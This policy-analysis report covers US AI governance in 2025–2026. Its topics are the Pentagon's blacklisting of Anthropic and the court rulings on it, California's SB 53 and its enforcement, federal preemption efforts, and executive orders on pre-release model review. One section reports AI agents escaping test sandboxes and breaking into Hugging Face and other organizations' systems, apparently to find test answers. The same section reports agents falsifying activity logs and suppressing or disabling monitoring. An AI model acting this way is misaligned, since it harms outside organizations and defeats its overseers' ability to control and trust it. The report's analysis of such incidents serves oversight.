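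In a March 2024 memo, President Biden's budget office told agencies to test AI that could affect people's safety or rights, assess its likely effects and monitor it in use. Agencies had until December 2024 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. In a second memo that fall, on purchasing, the office told agencies to obtain the information and access they would need from vendors.

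The Trump administration replaced both memos in April 2025. The new versions still required testing, impact assessments and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, but put more weight on speed, competition and American products. In July 2025, an executive order added that the language models agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral.

The safety terms in these rules mostly protect people affected by the government's use of AI. An agency that buys a model to screen benefit claims has to check whether the model wrongly rejects people, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon. The memos also exempt national security systems, so they do not cover much of the military's most dangerous work.

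Military purchasing rules then moved toward fewer restrictions on AI use. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a term allowing "any lawful use", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Under that term, a vendor cannot forbid a lawful use, even if it thinks its model is too unreliable for the job.

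### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, its policy for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

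In fall 2025, the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. He also said AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

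Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to giving a company any say over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that officials call it in real time whenever they wanted an exception to its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports, which Anthropic filed in court, identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

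*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, because soldiers need to know what their software will do and voters cannot remove Anthropic's executives. But the Pentagon did much more than change suppliers.

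### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

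The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on projects unrelated to defense. In early March he issued formal designations under two procurement laws that let the government exclude suppliers whose products endanger its systems. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed his formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

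Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in her case on March 26. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation. The court weighed financial harm to one company against interference with the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

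### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in her case, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms does not fit that definition. She also found no evidence that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, which the law required him to do. The government conceded that no statute authorized his wider boycott.

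The Pentagon's technical argument had also weakened. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But Anthropic's unrebutted evidence showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and could not see the Pentagon's prompts. To change Claude, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. Lin noted that many other technology vendors could try the same thing.

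Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Michael wrote in his memo supporting the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. She rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another AI vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

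### The appeals court upholds the exclusion

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed that case, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He considered the company's good intentions irrelevant because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

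| | California district court | D.C. appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Did Anthropic fit the definition?** | No, because open disagreement over a contract is not sabotage | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Milder measures** | No evidence that Hegseth seriously considered them | A clean break was reasonable |
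| **Notice to Anthropic** | Should have come before the exclusion | Could come afterward, because the Pentagon had reason to act quickly |
| **Result** | For Anthropic on the designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott | Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contractors' Pentagon work stands |

The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic's restrictions could do. Lin described the military usage policy as a limit only on paper, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas thought the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that a defense system relying on Claude might therefore fail to engage. Claude had refused some government requests before. In the clearest example in Lin's ruling, it refused requests from the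 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

On the First Amendment, Katsas relied mainly on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years, and the Pentagon had kept buying from it. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term, according to the opinion excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But the Pentagon had also tolerated the usage restrictions for two years, so the timing alone does not settle whether it retaliated. Lin's finding of retaliation is most convincing on the attempt to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work, because the refusal explains that attempt much less well than it explains excluding Claude from military systems.

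In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive conduct, like the sabotage the law lists beside it. Otherwise, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. National Law Review warns that, under the majority's reading, a software company could be a supply-chain risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay. The government would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary to protect national security, but the court gave it considerable discretion in making that finding.

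The majority's reading poses a problem for safety rules in general. Developers routinely train models to refuse to help with biological weapons, and their safety plans often rely on those refusals. If training a model to refuse counts as manipulation, one agency could have grounds to exclude a product because of a precaution that another agency wants.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no broadly important legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

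### When the customer is also the overseer

The government's leverage over Anthropic came mainly from its power to label a supplier a security risk, which it used after failing to get the terms it wanted as a customer. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would not have hurt Anthropic much, because the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year and investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least 20 times the agreement's annual value.

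Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs. The Pentagon answered that ending its own contracts would leave Claude inside products it bought from other contractors. That concern is reasonable, but Lin found that Michael's memo had never mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to address it.

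Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Commerce Department offices removed Anthropic's products in early March, but CAISI, which is part of the same department, still had a testing agreement with the company in May. CAISI depends on companies to volunteer their models and speak frankly about the models' weaknesses. A developer may be less willing to do that if it thinks another agency could use what it says in a contract dispute. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

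Competition also weakens a vendor's restrictions. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of its break with Anthropic. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater." Whatever the quality of those safeguards, the Pentagon could avoid one supplier's limits by switching to another supplier.

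A statute could protect such limits much better. If Congress banned lethal autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance that Anthropic feared, a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would not permit them. The ban would apply whichever company the Pentagon chose, and no company would have to risk its business to defend the limits.

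## The first year of the state laws: incidents, enforcement and federal opposition

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the only state law that year that made frontier developers publish and follow safety plans, since New York's law starts in 2027 and the matching duty in Illinois starts in 2028. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems, and none of these incidents had triggered the law's reporting rule.

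### The published frameworks

Anthropic released its SB 53 compliance plan on December 19, 2025, before any other major developer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI, which already had a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework, added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the new legal requirements.

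By July, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. The institute thought the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. SB 53 requires a framework to discuss thresholds, outside assessors and internal governance, but does not require numerical thresholds, an audit or a named decision-maker.

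Companies can also weaken their frameworks without making it obvious. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of developers' frameworks and compared the changes with what each company said it had changed. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the company did not say which commitment had changed and in what direction, and for 30% it did not even mention the general type of commitment. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them.

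These figures describe industry practice, not violations of SB 53, because some of the revisions predate the law. An AI model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. But the study does identify a gap in SB 53, which makes a company justify a material change to its framework but not list what changed. A company could say it had "streamlined" its testing without disclosing that it had dropped outside testers. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy. For its separate SB 53 framework, it publishes a list of changes but has withdrawn the earlier versions, so readers can't check the list against them.

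### A watchdog accuses OpenAI

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said the company had released the model without them.

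OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

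Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a developer can benefit from its own unclear drafting.

The Midas Project's September accusation was harder to dispute. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had promised to assign every new model a separate risk tier for hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the safety reports for the preview of GPT-5.6, its full release or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations of SB 53 that year.

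OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. That would answer the charge that it ignored its own framework, but SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a frontier model. Even if the state proved three violations, it could collect at most $3 million.

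### What the state knows

Developers send incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal. Cal OES's page about the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no figures on what the office has received. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027.

Legislators did not know much more. At an August 10 hearing covered by Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." SB 53 lets the office share incident reports with the legislature, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

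### Models that got out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

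Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had left their testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In early August, Meta said a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. An outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly and given the model internet access, according to a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026).

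The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. The table shows how the law's definition of a critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to the attack on Hugging Face.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or other unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | Nobody reported an injury or a theft of OpenAI's weights |
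| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | The known harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents falsified parts of their activity logs; whether the other conditions applied is debatable |

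Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, contrary to KQED's explanation. A stronger argument for the state's conclusion is that the deception did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But the developer makes that judgment first, and it can decide not to report without telling anyone.

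Anthropic's and Meta's incidents fit the definition even less well, because neither company reported injuries, a catastrophe or deception of its own staff.

A later disclosure from OpenAI comes closer to describing a reportable incident. In October the company said that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exclusion for tests would not apply to agents doing ordinary work. But OpenAI would have had to report the conduct only if the agents had used deception and the conduct showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

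A shorter deadline would have made no difference to the July incidents, because they fell outside the definition and so no deadline applied. SB 1047's wider definition included a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. He is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed that the attack increased the risk.

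There was no duty to report the attack, so the public learned about it from the victim and from OpenAI. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate, but limited their review to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded.

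On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had lobbied against the year before. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. One expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that this could also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. That is possible, but the proposal describes what had just gone wrong at OpenAI and would be useful whatever the company's motives. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that in September the company adopted its own disclosure policy, promising to lean toward publishing incidents "even when significance is uncertain".

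Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, regards the law as a first step and says California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The legislature could do this by requiring confidential reports whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system. This would add few trivial reports, because developers would have to report only if the model had entered someone else's computers.

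### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, neither of which seeks penalties under SB 53.

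Bonta brings the first claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organizations' systems, including Australian government websites, without permission.

The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that harms or endangers a community. According to International Business Times UK, Bonta argues that careless testing exposes companies, government bodies and people online to risks that outweigh any benefit to society. That argument does not depend on a training-compute threshold or on a catastrophe having already happened.

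The suit has already produced information that SB 53 did not. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the figure is higher than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation.

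OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. That objection doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI's own testing was careless, but it does point to a weakness of regulating through lawsuits. One company has to find out in court what it should have done, whereas a statute would give every developer the same duties in advance. No court had ruled on the allegations by early December.

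Bonta wants the court to order safer practices, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The count could be much higher for misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of its many deceptive communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

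The court order matters more than the fines. SB 53 gives Attorney General Rob Bonta no express power to halt dangerous testing, but a judge could halt it under the older laws if the state proved its case, which may take a long time. Local governments in California sued lead-paint manufacturers in 2000, pursued a public nuisance claim, and did not settle until 2019. Frontier developers release several generations of models in the time a major lawsuit usually takes, though Bonta could ask for a temporary order sooner.

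Other plaintiffs have tried similar approaches. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If a judge granted that request, the resulting rule would apply only to OpenAI and would be stricter than any that a state legislature has enacted for frontier developers.

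Older liability law can therefore fill some gaps in a safety statute, especially after a company has visibly lost control of a model, but it works less well as a replacement. In this case the state knew whom to investigate because Hugging Face had detected the break-in and OpenAI had admitted responsibility. A company whose unsafe test harmed no outsider might never receive a subpoena, and the older laws don't specify which tests to run.

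### The moratorium the Senate rejected

While California was still debating SB 53, Congress considered stopping states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it from the bill.

Bonta had opposed the ban in letters to Congress, arguing that AI changes so quickly that the country needs states to be able to respond, according to *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*, from the California Attorney General's office. Supporters of preemption tried again that fall through the annual defense bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected in November, and Congress passed the bill without preemption.

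### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of the money left over from a federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.

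The order did not make any state law unenforceable. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations authorized by Congress override conflicting state law. A president's instruction to federal agencies does not, unless it uses a power that Congress has granted. The order directed White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws, implying that the order itself did not preempt them.

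It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI that would override state rules. A valid federal regulation can override state law, but Congress gave the commission authority over communications by wire and radio, and it is doubtful that this authority covers how a developer tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

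The task force would need to persuade a judge that a state law was invalid. It could argue, for example, that the law places an excessive burden on commerce with other states. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in California came from other states. Under that ruling, companies that operate nationally cannot defeat a state safety law just by showing that it affects their business elsewhere.

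The First Amendment may be a greater threat to SB 53, because the law compels companies to publish information. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a different California law, which requires developers to summarize their training data. A lower court refused to block that law, and the company appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that the appeals court could apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, and so also endanger SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. California wants the court to use a much more lenient test, which ordinary disclosure laws usually pass. SB 53's requirement to follow a safety plan would be easier to defend than its requirement to publish one, but the state would struggle to enforce a plan it could not see.

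The federal government can pressure states by threatening to withhold grants without first winning a lawsuit, although states can challenge the grant conditions. The 2018 appeals court ruling against withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement would support a challenge to AI-related conditions that Congress never authorized.

The order did not stop the main frontier safety laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois enacted its stricter law in July 2026. SB 53 remained in force. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from trying to pass similar laws, though this is difficult to measure. It also instructed federal lawyers to bring cases that could still change the law.

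### A patchwork with no federal standard

Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow dozens of different rules for one product. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules, treats state laws as experiments that could inform a federal framework and reduce companies' compliance costs. It finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

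That finding weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety. New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, so a large developer could often meet the strictest version of each rule everywhere. Compliance costs would grow if many more states passed laws with incompatible requirements. One state may also set policy for people who cannot vote there, which is a reasonable objection even when compliance is cheap.

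Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local after the 2026 incidents that they did not regret asking. Khanna still thought the federal government should regulate AI and called for an institute with power over reinforcement learning. But Congress had not created such a regulator, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules for ten years without replacing them with a federal safety standard.

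SB 53 already allows a less drastic solution. California can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as its own. A developer that follows those federal rules then satisfies the state's, even if the federal rules don't require a report to California. Congress could spare companies duplicate reports by passing a reporting law that meets this test, but it had not done so by December 2026.

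## The federal voluntary system of 2026: release reviews and the White House Accord

While the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating frontier AI, it began reviewing new models itself. In April 2026, Trump officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI transparency bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. By the end of June, the government had driven Anthropic's best models off the market and was approving OpenAI's customers one at a time.

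### Why the White House wanted early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find software flaws that other systems missed. The company gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Glasswing, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The Miami Herald reported that the model worried security officials and changed how federal policymakers thought about frontier releases.

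The administration had treated AI safety rules mainly as a burden on American industry, but a model that can break into networks also threatens the government's own computers. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said the White House's own rhetoric had put it in a difficult position, because it had campaigned against guardrails and had no other word for what it now wanted.

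The New York Times reported on May 4 that the White House was considering an AI working group and a government review of new models. Officials had described some of the plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to have the power to block their release.

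### From 90 days to 30

A draft executive order would have let the government study new models for 90 days before public release. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 but canceled the ceremony about three hours before it, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly told him of industry concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing system.

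In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), Frazier and Rozenshtein criticized both the decision and the way Trump made it. They considered the draft about as modest as a federal response could be, since it was voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. If even that was too much, they argued, then voluntary measures were the "ceiling" of the administration's policy, not its floor. They accepted that a long review would delay companies that cooperated, and that a secret benchmark would help officials pick winners. But they argued that without a settled procedure, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. After a serious scare it would improvise under pressure, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

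Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Its text was nearly identical to the leaked draft (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), but after industry pushback the review period had fallen to 30 days, according to PPC Land (2026).

A developer that submits its model may release it later than a rival that does not, and the shorter window reduces that disadvantage. It also eases the testers' workload. Neil Chilson, the former Federal Trade Commission technologist who had criticized Biden's order, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, a 90-day window would put about six models under review at once and a 30-day window about two. But the shorter window also gives the government two fewer months to find flaws and help companies fix them.

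### What section 3 provides

Most of the order is about defending computers against hackers. It directs agencies to protect their own networks, sets up a clearinghouse led by the Treasury to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors. Section 3 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) deals with new models, and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a benchmark and a voluntary framework.

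A classified benchmarking process measures how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A direct test of ability avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds because it covers a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if the model hacks well enough. But a developer that does not know the benchmark threshold cannot predict whether its next model will cross it. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

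The framework is supposed to let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as a period before public release. A developer that gave the government access on September 1 could give its partners the model on October 1. The order does not specify how long partners should have the model before the public does, so the public release could come the same day or much later.

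Section 3 ends with a clause, meant to reassure the industry, stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing because it only stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority. They keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

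### The export order against Anthropic

On June 9 Anthropic released to the general public Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its new Mythos 5 model. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's employees. Under export law, letting a foreign national in California use a controlled technology can count as exporting it. An online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

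Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised the alarm. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributes the letter to concern about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The administration said Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

The department has long used such letters to tell chip companies that they need a license to sell to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because no export rule had previously restricted the models and the letter kept them from every foreign national. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that export specialists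 doubted the department had this authority, because customers use AI models remotely and the export regulations do not control remote access. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on June 26, letting Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and for its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he lifted all the controls on June 30. Lutnick credited Anthropic's work with the government, but it was not clear how the company had dealt with the original concern.

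The letter relied on export law, so it did not violate Executive Order 14409. It showed that the government could take a model off the market whether or not the developer had volunteered for anything. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted this kind of improvisation 17 days earlier. They were less accurate in calling voluntary measures the upper limit, since the administration went well past them. Signing the order had not helped, because the agencies still had seven weeks to design the procedure it called for.

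The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so it is much harder to judge whether it was right about the danger. Even the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which condemned the lack of rules, accepted that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6

On June 25, The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* first reported that the government wanted a slower launch for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the request to two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the US government had asked an American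 AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo quoted by Quartz (2026) that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary and temporary, and said in a blog post that it should not become the "long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

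CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed that the administration had given permission. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary.

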